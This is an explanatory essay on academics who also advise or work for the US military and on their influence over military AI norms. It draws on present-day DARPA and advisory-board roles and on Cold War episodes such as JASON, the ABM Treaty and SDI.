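# University researchers who also work for the military, and their influence on military AI

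## Who are the dual-role researchers, and what is the dispute about them?

Dual-role researchers hold a university post and also advise a defense organization, receive its funding or serve inside it. Many work in artificial intelligence. In the United States they deal mainly with the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025. Some serve on its advisory boards for a few days a year, and others leave campus for several years to run its research programs.

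People disagree about what the military gets from dual-role researchers. One side holds that they bring in safety norms (shared rules, legally binding or not, about what people may build or do) that officers and contractors would not have come up with alone. The other side holds that they change the weapons little and mainly supply legitimacy, meaning the belief of the public, staff, lawmakers or allies that an activity is proper.

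Gregory Allen made an early case for taking part in military work in June 2018, just after Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to classify images in drone footage. About 4,000 of Google's 85,000 employees had signed a petition against building "warfare technology". In *AI researchers should help with some military work* (2018), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Allen called such withdrawals a "great moral hazard". He argued that armies will adopt AI as surely as they adopted electricity, and will need talented researchers to avoid crossing ethical lines. Two months later, more than 2,400 AI researchers had pledged not to build weapons that choose their own human targets. Knight (2018) reported that Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the same think tank, thought the pledge was not enough and wanted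 researchers to explain the limits of AI to soldiers and policymakers.

Later versions of the argument identify specific gaps that only specialists could fill. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a new review after a "substantial" update to a system's model, but does not define "substantial". In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers should therefore help write the rules. (Lushenko works at the US Army War College.) Fujimoto and Benz (2026) make a similar case about treaties in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could tell a banned SS-20 missile from the outwardly identical SS-25 by measuring neutrons. No equivalent instrument exists for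 AI models, and researchers rather than diplomats would have to invent one.

All this shows that experts have something to offer militaries, but not that militaries accept it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues themselves describe AI researchers as largely cut off from discussions of how to govern military AI.

Critics argue that a professor's involvement with the military can make weapons work respectable, even if the professor never defends a weapon. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) call AI researchers "implicated subjects", a term for people who contribute to a harm or benefit from it without directing it. They argue that even a military grant for basic research brings universities and the military closer, makes their relationship seem normal, and helps people and knowledge move into weapons work. They cite Widder and colleagues, who studied Pentagon grant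 calls and concluded that the label "basic research" gives scientists moral cover while enlisting them in a military agenda.

### Five roles

How much a dual-role researcher can change, or say in public, depends a good deal on the terms of the job.

Victoria Coleman, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, advises the Pentagon as a member of its new Science, Technology and Innovation Board (STIB). STIB's biography of her, *Victoria Coleman*, also lists earlier posts as chief scientist of the Air Force and director of DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The board is a federal advisory committee, a panel that a US agency sets up under the Federal Advisory Committee Act to get outside advice, which the agency may ignore. Under the Department of War's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board Charter*, filed in February 2026, members receive travel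 costs but no pay, so a professor on the board still relies on a university salary. Only the secretary or deputy secretary can appoint members, and each appointment comes up for renewal every year. Senior officials assign the board's tasks in writing. A Pentagon employee approves every meeting, prepares the agenda, attends throughout and may adjourn the meeting.

The board can close a meeting, for instance to discuss classified material, and members with clearances are not allowed to publish what they learn there. The charter does not limit their other writing. The Pentagon can remove an adviser simply by not renewing the appointment. An adviser who objects can resign without losing income, which gives advisers more freedom than most people in military research have.

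Grant holders are in a different position, because the money pays for their research. The best-known source is DARPA, which the US government created in response to the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of Sputnik. It pays outside teams to attempt high-risk research of military value. DARPA says its purpose is to create and prevent "technological surprise", and its 2026 budget is $4.322 billion. One of its grant holders is Mohammad Hajiaghayi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. According to the university's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery with AI*, he leads a $2.6 million project, shared with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to build AI "co-authors" for mathematicians. The project is about proofs, and part of the dispute is whether such work counts as military research at all.

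DARPA sets out its terms on secrecy in its solicitations, which are public calls for research proposals. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026) states that publication of fundamental research will stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". But the government alone decides whether a project is fundamental, and it writes publication limits into awards for work that is not. Teams that expect to do classified work must submit a security plan covering their facilities and the clearances of key staff. DARPA also screens the senior people on a fundamental research grant for foreign influence. It cannot dismiss a professor, but it can stop funding the work, and a professor who gives up a grant may have students and staff who depend on it.

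Patrick Shafto, a professor of mathematics and computer science at Rutgers University, joined DARPA in September 2023, according to the agency's profile page, *Patrick Shafto*. He manages the program that funds Hajiaghayi's project, according to the news site SpaceWar. A program manager designs a research program, picks the teams and supervises them.

Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, was a program manager at DARPA from 2011 to 2014 and describes the job in *Serving as a DARPA PM* (Fisher, 2021). Fisher kept tenure at Tufts, which went on paying Fisher's salary, and DARPA reimbursed the university. They did this under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which the American Bar Association describes as an exchange program between federal agencies and outside bodies such as universities. Professors on this arrangement can spend one day a week at their home university,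 for example supervising doctoral students, so they need not give up publishing. Nobody may serve as a DARPA program manager for more than six years.

A new DARPA program manager has to answer a standard list of questions about a proposed program: what it aims to do, without jargon; what is new in the approach; who cares; and what the risks, cost and tests of success are. None of the questions is about law or ethics, though the one about risks leaves room for both. The manager then has thirty minutes to present the idea to DARPA's leaders and thirty more to answer their questions. If they approve, the manager writes the solicitation, chooses teams with help from a committee of government experts, and later watches for approaches that are no longer worth pursuing. Some proposals are classified, and the manager needs a clearance to read them. Program managers spend the agency's money, whereas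 board advisers only make recommendations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* describes the managers' trust and autonomy as central to how the agency works. By Fisher's count, DARPA had about a hundred program managers in 2021, overseeing thousands of researchers.

Some researchers can do military work full time without leaving their university, because it runs a laboratory for that work. Milan Nikolich is a senior researcher at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which works mainly for military sponsors, often in secret. The laboratory pays its staff largely from those sponsors' contracts. Many need security clearances, and staff can publish sponsored work only as far as the sponsor allows. The laboratory's managers hire and dismiss them, and a sponsor can put their jobs at risk by canceling a contract.

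Nikolich also chairs the Pentagon's new board. Johns Hopkins APL announced that Nikolich and a colleague, James Gosler, would keep their laboratory jobs while serving, and quoted Gosler on the board's "external and independent mindset". Both advisers draw their pay from a laboratory that depends on the department they advise, though Gosler may well be right about the mindset. People also move between roles. Erica Briscoe went from research director of a similar laboratory at the University of Maryland to program manager at DARPA in 2022, according to her agency profile.

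The ethicist in residence is the newest and least defined of these jobs. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, became DARPA's first visiting scholar for ELSI, the ethical, legal and societal implications of a technology. *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024) presents Crootof as holding both posts at once, which gives her an academic platform outside the agency. DARPA's *Introducing ELSI* (2024) describes the scholar's task as developing a process by which ethical questions can inform programs. It mentions no power to stop a program, and it does not specify who pays the scholar, what the scholar may see or who could end the appointment. An official could want an ethicist for any of the benefits DARPA lists, which include anticipating consequences, reducing harm, "maximizing the potential application space" and dialogue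 with the public.

### How to tell influence from endorsement

Four questions can show whether academics changed a norm:

- Did they propose something the military would not have done anyway?
- Did the military adopt it?
- Did it change a design, a purchase or an operation?
- Did it outlast the officials who adopted it?

Fisher's own program is a useful test case. Fisher wanted DARPA to invest in formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that software does what it should and nothing else. The conventional wisdom was that they worked only on toy problems. DARPA put $80 million into the program over four and a half years. In 2017, a team of professional hackers who already had full control of one walled-off part of a Boeing helicopter's mission computer tried and failed to break out of it and disrupt the aircraft in flight, with two test pilots on board. DARPA's 2026 solicitation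 still names formal methods as the agency's preferred way to make software resilient.

That is a good score, with some reservations. The evidence that DARPA would not have done it anyway is Fisher's own account. The idea also did not have to survive entirely without its sponsor, because Fisher was due to return in 2021 as deputy director of the same office, which DARPA (2026) has since renamed. More importantly, the program made a military helicopter harder to hijack but did not limit what anyone may do with one. Commanders want reliable software, whereas rules about whom a machine may target, or when a human must decide, can slow them down or restrict their actions. Success with reliability is therefore weak evidence that academics can win arguments over such rules.

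Judging whether these researchers lend legitimacy to military AI requires different questions, such as whether officials cited academics when they answered critics, whether public support for the work or recruitment into it changed afterwards, and whether the range of options under debate narrowed. The narrowing is the hardest to detect. If a panel is made up of experts on how to supervise a weapon, there may be nobody on it to ask whether to build the weapon. Working with the military doesn't have to narrow the debate, though. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want researchers to work with the military on standards for AI weapons, but the same paper calls for outright bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on AI systems that command human soldiers.

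An adviser who gets a real safeguard adopted makes a military program safer and easier to defend in public, and gives the public some reason to trust it more. The AI ethics principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, which a board of executives and academics drafted, could in principle have made its programs both safer and more trusted. Advisers can also bargain with their reputations, since officials who want an endorsement may accept a restriction to get it. So critics need to show that academics increased trust in a program more than they improved its safety, not just that they lent it legitimacy.

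Evidence on either point is hard to find because of secrecy. Outsiders can't tell whether a researcher in a closed meeting objected successfully or said nothing. Even the funding is hard to trace. Quantum Scientists for Disarmament (2026), a group of physicists who oppose military research, found information on defense-funded university projects "often hidden and difficult to reach" and wants a public database of these projects.

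The way researchers become military advisers also makes their influence hard to judge. The Department of War said in May 2026 that it had picked its newest advisers for their "disruptive mindset and commitment to the American warfighter". People who reject military work seldom volunteer for it, and those who resist it at their universities risk their careers and resources, according to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026). If advisers and officials agree, the advice may have persuaded the officials, or the officials may have chosen people who already agreed with them.

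The biggest difficulty is that nobody can observe how the same program would go without its academics, and Allen's argument for joining depends on that. Refusing gives up influence and gains nothing if military AI will arrive at the same pace regardless of who refuses, but the advice to join looks much weaker if refusal slows the work or makes officials offer better terms. Allen asserted that adoption was inevitable, but the comparison with electricity does not show how much particular researchers could delay or redirect it.

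### Duty and refusal

Some people judge dual-role researchers without considering their influence. One position is that academics have a duty to help a democracy, whatever the effect on norms. Quantum Scientists for Disarmament, who reject this position, report that the head of a leading German university recently urged universities to give up their neutrality and expand military research in defense of "freedom and democracy". Allen had earlier observed, in a CNAS publication, that the United States, Russia and China all expect military power to depend on AI, which supports the case for such a duty. Someone who accepts the duty can approve of a professor who made an army more capable without improving any rules.

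The physicists take the opposite position. They refuse any military use of their research and oppose all military funding. They answer the argument from democracy by saying that governments change, so work done for a liberal state may later serve an illiberal one. That risk is real, but it also applies to police forces and tax records, and a democracy that cannot defend itself may lose its freedom sooner. Their other objection, which is easier to check, is that a university that comes to rely on defense money finds it very hard to stop taking it.

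Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia also advise researchers to refuse if they are in a position to, and concede that tenured professors can do so more easily than students. They start from the belief that killing a person is always a profound and irreparable harm. This separates them from critics who complain that advisers are only there for show. Giving the advisers real power would answer that complaint, but it would not persuade someone who objects to the weapons themselves.

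## What did scientists achieve in the Cold War by advising the Pentagon, and by refusing it?

American physicists had to choose whether to advise the military long before AI researchers did. Many of their secret reports and private letters have since become public, so historians can compare what the physicists hoped to achieve with what the government did.

### The Vietnam barrier

JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists who have written technical studies for the US government since 1960. In the 1960s its members, known as Jasons, kept their university jobs and spent about six weeks each summer on military problems. They had a good deal of freedom. Seymour Deitchman, in *An Insider's Account*, recalls that they chose their own topics and that he never knew the Pentagon to turn one down. (Deitchman was a defense analyst who worked with them in 1966.)

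That summer, several Jasons wanted to find an alternative to bombing North Vietnam. Working with colleagues from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), they reported in August that the bombing had had no measurable effect on North Vietnam's ability to fight in the South. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) reports that Senate investigators later credited the study with a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense. The bombing continued, however, and American aircraft flew about 108,000 bombing sorties over the North in 1967, up from about 25,000 in 1965.

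The scientists also offered McNamara an alternative. Correll's *Igloo White*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, traces the idea to Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and part-time Pentagon consultant. In January 1966 Fisher proposed a 160-mile barrier of mines and barbed wire across Vietnam and Laos. The Jasons redesigned it around electronic sensors. Aircraft would scatter microphones and small mines over the trails that North Vietnam used to move soldiers and supplies south. Some of the mines were the size of an aspirin and only made a noise for the microphones to pick up. Others, dropped at a density of 50,000 per square kilometer, could blow off a foot. When the sensors detected trucks or soldiers, aircraft would drop cluster bombs, each holding about 600 bomblets filled with steel pellets. The scientists chose cluster bombs because they killed over a wide area, so the sensors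 did not have to be precise.

Deitchman says the scientists told McNamara that the barrier had about a one-in-twenty chance of success. McNamara approved it anyway in September 1966, without waiting for the views of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The scientists' written report was much more optimistic. They calculated that the system would detect nearly everything moving on the roads and well-used trails and destroy about 30% of it, but only if the enemy took no countermeasures. They discussed countermeasures, such as decoys, separately and without numbers. Robert Ginsburgh, a military aide at the White House who favored more bombing, complained that the scientists had judged the bombing far more strictly than their own barrier. His complaint was fair, because they had criticized the bombing's planners for the same kind of false precision.

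George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had been President Eisenhower's science adviser, opposed the war and hesitated to work on the barrier. He agreed only after he asked McNamara whether a successful barrier would be used to end the bombing and McNamara promised to try.

Kistiakowsky never got the restriction. McNamara later told him that policy could not change until the barrier "proved itself militarily". At the end of 1967, McNamara lost his job, and nobody else had to keep his promise. Kistiakowsky resigned from the project in January 1968. About seventy colleagues wrote to support him, but most of the project's other scientific advisers, who had talked of resigning together, stayed. Some thought they would have just as little influence if they left. Others hoped for a new policy when President Johnson announced that he would not run again.

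By then the barrier was failing at what it was built to do. A Pentagon review in the spring of 1968 found that nobody followed up almost half of the targets that the sensors reported, often because of bad weather. Aircraft attacked only half of the confirmed targets, and about a third of those attacks failed. One official put the cost at more than $55,000 for each vehicle destroyed or damaged. The military never finished the barrier. It dropped about 20,000 sensors along the trails to choose bombing targets in Laos, and then used the technology in the ground war in South Vietnam.

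At JASON's 25th anniversary in 1984, Gordon MacDonald, who had worked on the barrier, praised the project as a model of effective advice because the scientists had a powerful customer who could act on their proposals. This is a fair account of how the hardware got built, but it also explains why the scientists' political aim failed, since the customer was free to use the hardware without pursuing that aim.

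### A study against nuclear weapons

Four Jasons who disliked the Vietnam War tried to prevent the use of nuclear weapons in it. Freeman Dyson, a physicist at Princeton, remembered an official suggesting that it might be a good idea to "throw in a nuke now and then" to keep the other side guessing. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967) therefore examined what would happen if the United States used small nuclear weapons there.

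They deliberately left morality out of their analysis. One of them, the physicist Steven Weinberg, explains in *What is JASON?* that ethical arguments would have made it look biased. He adds that the analysis was honest, but that he would not have taken part if he had expected it to favor the weapons.

The military case against using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam began with the difficulty of finding targets. Vietnamese forces moved through the jungle in small groups, and a bigger bomb would not help locate them in time. Nuclear blasts could block a trail with fallen trees, but soldiers would eventually clear it. American forces were more exposed because they were concentrated in large fixed bases. If the Soviet Union responded by supplying North Vietnam with about a hundred ten-kiloton weapons, a coordinated strike on 70 targets would leave the American force in Vietnam "essentially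 annihilated". Any use of nuclear weapons might also lead to a general war. The Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* includes the judgment that the political effects would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

Deitchman thinks the study had the desired effect. He returned to a Pentagon job in the fall of 1966 and heard no more talk of nuclear weapons, so he inferred that McNamara had read the results and ended the discussion. *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, from the government watchdog POGO, repeats his account as a success story for independent advice.

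The rest of the evidence is against him. The study's cover is dated March 1967, months after the talk supposedly stopped, although Weinberg thinks the work was done the previous summer. When journalists asked McNamara about the study decades later, he did not remember it. Neither did Harold Brown, who had been the Pentagon's head of research until around the time of the study. Most scholars believe Johnson and McNamara opposed using nuclear weapons in Vietnam anyway.

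Talk of using nuclear weapons returned in early 1968, when North Vietnamese forces surrounded the American base at Khe Sanh. *How Close Did the United States Actually Get to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Milonopoulos, 2018) describes how a military planning group in Okinawa began preparing for nuclear strikes, under the code name Fracture Jaw, without the president's knowledge. Johnson learned how far the plans had gone after rumors reached the press, and he angrily shut them down. Milonopoulos concludes that earlier pessimistic studies, including the one from 1967, seem to have done little to discourage the planners.

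Deitchman says that at Khe Sanh the barrier's sensors helped American artillery find the besieging troops, and that conventional firepower then made nuclear weapons unnecessary. If he is right, the Jasons' barrier may have done more than their argument to keep the war non-nuclear. But his account is uncertain, because a Pentagon report from April 1968 said that enemy forces near Khe Sanh seemed to be escaping detection.

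Dyson claimed little for the study. He thought it might have helped the people arguing against nuclear weapons if Johnson had ever seriously considered using them. That seems right. The study's argument was good, but anyone with the power to order the use of nuclear weapons may never have wanted to.

Secrecy also hurt the physicists who wrote the nuclear study. In 1971 newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of the war. Readers learned about the barrier and the bombing studies, but they learned only the nuclear study's title, which sounded sinister. Protesters began to confront Jasons at universities and conferences. Parallel Narratives' *Science Against the People*, an activist text, describes a 1972 meeting in Trieste where 300 people denounced five Jason physicists as war criminals. Weinberg, one of the five, had wanted nothing to do with the war, but he could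 not tell anyone what was in the nuclear study while it was classified.

Some critics knew that the Jasons had meant well. Fred Branfman of Project Air War, a research group opposed to the bombing, called them "lesser, rather than greater, war criminals". He wanted them to resign or leak documents. Bridger cites an estimate that as many as nine resigned after the barrier failed. JASON replaced them, looking for what its organizers called "bright applied types", and kept advising the Pentagon until the department canceled its contract in 2019.

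### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Scientists had more success opposing missile defense. In 1967 the Johnson administration decided to build an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which would fire interceptors at incoming nuclear missiles. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who advised the White House and the Pentagon, and the physicist Hans Bethe criticized the plan in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They argued that an enemy could overwhelm the system with decoys and other tricks that cost much less than the defense.

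The scientists also argued that missile defense would be dangerous. Each superpower held back from attacking because it could not survive the other's retaliation. A country that seemed to have a working defense might think it could strike first and then stop whatever missiles its enemy had left. Its enemy would expect this and build more missiles. On this view, both countries would be safer if they agreed to stay vulnerable.

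The campaign against the system was unusual because so many insiders joined it publicly. Garwin, who sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, urged senators to vote against the president's program. In 1970 all four former White House science advisers, including Kistiakowsky, and two Jasons testified against Safeguard, President Nixon's version of the system. In a 1969 poll at a meeting of the American Physical Society, 76% of the 1,216 physicists who voted opposed the system.

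In August 1969 the Senate let Safeguard go ahead by a single vote, and the United States later built one site. Bridger therefore gives the scientists slightly too much credit in writing that their unity and technical arguments persuaded Congress to oppose the program and prepared the way for a treaty. Still, a president who had won by one vote could expect trouble getting money for a dozen sites. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites, and two years later they cut the limit to one.

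The political scientist Emanuel Adler gives scientists a much larger role, going back to the 1950s. His 1992 article, summarized in *Adler Emergence of Cooperation* (2008), describes what he calls an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what governments should do about it. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so leaders had to rely on theories instead of experience. A group of American scientists and strategists developed the theory that rivals could make war less likely by jointly limiting certain weapons. Members brought the theory into government and explained it to Soviet colleagues, and both governments eventually wrote it into the treaty.

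Adler argues that military and economic facts do not explain this by themselves. Two countries afraid of nuclear war could have tried to disarm completely or to build the best defenses they could. Somebody had to persuade them that defenses were a problem. When McNamara proposed that idea to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin rejected it because he thought defending one's own people was obviously moral, but five years later his government signed a treaty based on it.

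James Cameron, a researcher at King's College London, notes that the 1972 agreements fitted well with the thinking of Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory. This fit is weaker evidence of the theory's influence than it looks, because people with other aims may have wanted the same treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) separates three reasons for limiting weapons: to get rid of them, to make the balance between rivals more stable, and to gain an advantage. It argues that successful agreements have usually served more than one of these purposes, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty advanced all three.

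For instance, an American official who cared only about advantage had a good reason to sign the treaty. Congress might refuse to pay for a large American system, and without a treaty the Soviet Union could go on building its own. Such an official did not need to accept the physicists' arguments about stability, but he did have to believe that Congress was turning against the system, and the physicists had helped cause that change. The objection therefore weakens Adler's claim that a shared idea produced the treaty, but it still allows that the scientists played an important part.

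This is a strong result on the tests for influence set out earlier. The scientists proposed a limit that the Joint Chiefs did not want, both governments adopted it, and it stopped them from building nationwide defenses. It lasted for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. A commenter on *The Emergence of Cooperation*, an online post recommending Adler's article, reports having used the article to draw lessons for governing military AI.

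The scientists lost access to the White House because they publicly opposed the president's policies. James Killian, Eisenhower's first science adviser, thought that an adviser who could not support the president's policies should resign, and he never accepted Garwin's decision to campaign against them while on the committee. Nixon withdrew an offer to make Franklin Long, a chemist who opposed the ABM system, head of the National Science Foundation. In 1973 he abolished the advisory committee. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel concluded that he did so because it was "not exploitable enough". Later presidents rebuilt the White House advisory system in a weaker form.

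### MIT and its laboratories

MIT was working on both missile defense and ways to defeat it. Its Lincoln Laboratory studied how to tell real warheads from decoys, which any missile defense would need to do. Its Instrumentation Laboratory designed guidance for the Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile that carried several warheads and so could overwhelm a defense. Lincoln had also developed radar for detecting people and vehicles under jungle foliage, and newspapers reported that its staff had gone to Vietnam to demonstrate the radar.

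On March 4, 1969, researchers and students at MIT stopped work for a day to discuss the military uses of science. The Union of Concerned Scientists grew out of the protest. Its founders wrote that Vietnam had "shaken our confidence" in the government's ability to make humane decisions. That spring, MIT appointed a panel led by William Pounds, the dean of its management school, to review the two laboratories.

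The panel asked the laboratories to do more nonmilitary research, but its members disagreed about what a university owes to outsiders who want its help. Noam Chomsky, the MIT linguist, rejected the idea that a university stays neutral by doing whatever research its sponsors request. A University of Michigan committee debating the same question thought a university would violate its professors' freedom by imposing moral rules on research, but it still recommended a ban on research whose specific purpose was to kill or incapacitate people.

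Converting the laboratories was difficult because few civilian sponsors could replace the Pentagon. MIT decided to give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, which it had renamed after the laboratory's founder, Charles Stark Draper. It became an independent nonprofit in 1973. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, even though the Pentagon provided 98% of Lincoln's funding in the late 1960s and only a little more than half of the Instrumentation Laboratory's. The Instrumentation Laboratory also built the guidance system for the Apollo moon landings.

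The Draper laboratory continued to design guidance for submarine missiles, including the Trident, which replaced the Poseidon. Bridger asks whether the critics had pushed military research "farther away from their means to restrain it". The worry is reasonable, because professors and students could question a laboratory that their own university ran but had no such power over an independent contractor. They had just forced the laboratory to defend its work before a panel while it was still part of the university.

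Other institutions willingly took on military work that the elite universities no longer wanted. In 1970 Asa Knowles, the president of Northeastern University in Boston, told defense contractors that they could avoid "extremist attitudes" by hiring his students. Northeastern's research contracts grew rapidly during the decade. The Pentagon had already begun spreading its money more widely through Project THEMIS, which gave $88 million to universities in 42 states. One historian thinks that antiwar pressure at places like MIT was part of the reason.

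Activists themselves judged the results mixed. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* credits the protests with driving military research off campus for a time, or at least making its purpose easier to see. Congress helped by passing the Mansfield Amendment, which required Pentagon-funded research to relate directly to military needs. But by the mid-1970s the Vietnam War was ending and the activists had moved on to other causes.

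Whether MIT's decision succeeded depends on what it was meant to achieve. People who thought a university should not build missiles got part of what they wanted, even if another organization built the same missiles, but historians have not been able to identify any way in which the decision led to fewer or less dangerous missiles. The more lasting result was the Union of Concerned Scientists, which survived and was ready when the next argument over missile defense began.

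### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program for a defense that would shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Critics called it Star Wars. Reagan had not consulted his White House Science Council. John Bardeen, a council member who had won the Nobel Prize in physics twice, resigned and complained that the White House was using him for his name.

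The best-known resignation came two years later, from David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada. He had worked for years on aircraft software for the US Navy and did not object to military research. In 1985 the Pentagon's SDI office hired him at $1,000 a day to join a panel advising on the computing the missile defense system would need. He resigned in June and explained why in a set of essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

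Parnas began by explaining why all software is hard to trust. A bridge built slightly too thin is usually only slightly weaker, but one wrong character in a program can make the whole thing fail. A large program can also be in so many states that nobody can test them all. Most software that people rely on became reliable because programmers released it, waited for it to fail and fixed what went wrong.

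The programmers of a missile defense would have to guess what Soviet missiles and decoys would look like, and the Soviet Union would try to make them guess wrong. Simulations would contain the same guesses. The only realistic test would be a nuclear attack, which would be over too quickly for anyone to find and correct a mistake, so the program would have to work the first time it was needed.

Parnas did not think better methods would solve the problem. Formal methods can only prove that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a complete specification for a battle against unknown weapons. (DARPA later used formal methods to protect a helicopter, but it is much easier to specify that a hacker must not take over the controls.) He was even less hopeful about AI. The expert systems of the time followed rules of thumb that programmers had collected by watching human experts,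 and Parnas thought this made their behavior harder to predict.

His argument was strongest against what Reagan had promised, a defense good enough to make nuclear missiles obsolete. A leaky defense might still help protect missile silos, for example. The rest of the panel replied in December 1985 that the software was feasible if the Pentagon chose a looser design, in which separate battle stations worked mostly on their own and one failure would not bring down the others. That would make each piece simpler to build, but the Pentagon would still be unable to test the system against a real attack.

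While Parnas was resigning, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois were circulating a pledge to refuse SDI money. Within six months, according to an organizer, 54% of the faculty at the country's top 14 physics departments had signed. By May 1986 the organizers counted about 6,500 signatures from professors, researchers and graduate students. Many signers accepted other military funding, so they were objecting to this program rather than to the Pentagon. In a 1986 survey of more than 450 members of the National Academy of Sciences working in relevant fields, over 80% also opposed SDI.

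The program still had the people it needed despite the pledge. Most of the work went to companies such as Lockheed and General Electric, to the nuclear weapons laboratories at Livermore and Los Alamos, and to Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT had kept. Some university scientists helped too. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Pulls Funding for Team of Academics* recounts that in 1983 Jasons worked out how to correct a laser beam for atmospheric distortion. The method was useful for both space weapons and telescopes, but it stayed secret until 1991, and some astronomers felt they had wasted years on a problem the Jasons had already solved.

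The pledge made it harder for the Pentagon to use the universities' reputations to legitimize SDI. In 1985 MIT's president, Paul Gray, accused the Pentagon of using research contracts to create an "implicit institutional endorsement" of SDI, and he told graduating students that MIT would not allow this. Caltech's president, the former Jason leader Marvin Goldberger, complained that the Pentagon had made one engineer's six-month contract look like support from the whole institute.

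Parnas influenced Congress differently, by giving it a specific technical question to ask, which its Office of Technology Assessment took up. In 1988 the office warned of a significant chance that the software would fail catastrophically the first time it was needed in a war. Other technical studies also weakened the case for the proposed weapons. The American Physical Society reported in 1987 on the most futuristic of them, lasers and particle beams, and Bridger describes its findings as damning.

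Congress gave SDI less money than Reagan requested every year, but funding still rose from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3 billion in 1987, in the middle of the boycott. We can't easily tell how much more Congress would have spent without the scientists, because it was also worried about the budget deficit and relations with the Soviet Union. In 1987 it effectively held SDI tests to the traditional, stricter reading of the ABM Treaty, a limit that an earlier generation of scientists had helped to establish and that Reagan wanted to escape. The Pentagon gradually reduced its plans, and when it closed the SDI office in 1993, it had spent about $30 billion without deploying the shield Reagan had described.

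### Why some of it worked

The scientists had the most effect when they took their case to people who could overrule the Pentagon. Congress controlled the money for missile defense but had no experts of its own who could match the military's, so a senator who doubted the program could use the help of Garwin or Parnas. By contrast, the nuclear study went only to the officials who had commissioned it. The protesters at MIT had power over the university, but the Pentagon could buy guidance systems elsewhere.

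It also mattered whether anyone could enforce what the scientists asked for. The ABM Treaty limited the number of missile-defense sites, and each country could count the other's from space. Kistiakowsky wanted McNamara to use the barrier only to scale down the war, but nobody could have enforced that even if McNamara had stayed, because once the sensors existed, commanders could use them however they liked.

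Public opposition was not a reliable method, as the growth of SDI's budget shows, and it lost the scientists their place in Nixon's White House. But Kistiakowsky tried both private advice and public opposition within a few years. In 1966 he got a private promise from the secretary of defense and ended up helping to extend a war he opposed. In 1970, with no official position to lose, he testified before Congress, and two years later the United States signed an agreement giving up most of the system he had spoken against.

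## How does Pentagon money reach academic AI research, and does it steer it?

The military funded the first American AI laboratories and initially gave them few instructions. In 1962 DARPA, then called ARPA, opened a computing office under J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had taught at MIT. He looked for talented people and gave them large, multiyear grants. In 1963 MIT got about $2 million for Project MAC, which included Marvin Minsky's AI group. DARPA soon supported AI laboratories at Stanford and at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. Their researchers worked on chess, theorem proving and robot arms, and they seldom had to explain how the military might use the results.

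The Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which tied Pentagon research to military needs, made this harder to justify. Congress softened the wording a year later, but DARPA's leaders kept asking for military relevance. George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977, pressed AI researchers especially hard. Fisher notes that Heilmeier originated the standard questions DARPA program managers still answer about a new program.

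In 1983 DARPA began organizing academic AI around military products. Through its Strategic Computing program, with a planned budget of $600 million over five years, it promised the Army a driverless vehicle, Air Force fighter pilots an electronic assistant and the Navy a battle-planning system. The planners expected these projects to drive basic research. A driverless vehicle needs computer vision, for example, so DARPA paid groups at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Maryland to work on vision while a defense contractor built the vehicle. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, in their history *Strategic Computing* (2002), estimate that the program spent about $1 billion over ten years. They conclude that it produced some valuable technology but never came near machine intelligence.

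### How a DARPA program works

DARPA's programs today look more like Strategic Computing than like Licklider's grants. In one of them, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), researchers taught AI to fight dogfights, or close-range air battles, first in computer simulation and then in real fighter jets.

A DARPA program starts with its manager, and the agency actively recruits managers from universities. In June 2026 it opened a call limited to academics and their institutions, according to the contract-listing site SamSearch (2026). The researchers it picks will serve as program managers, and DARPA may also fund their own research ideas. The term is two years, which DARPA can extend to four, according to Govly, another listing site.

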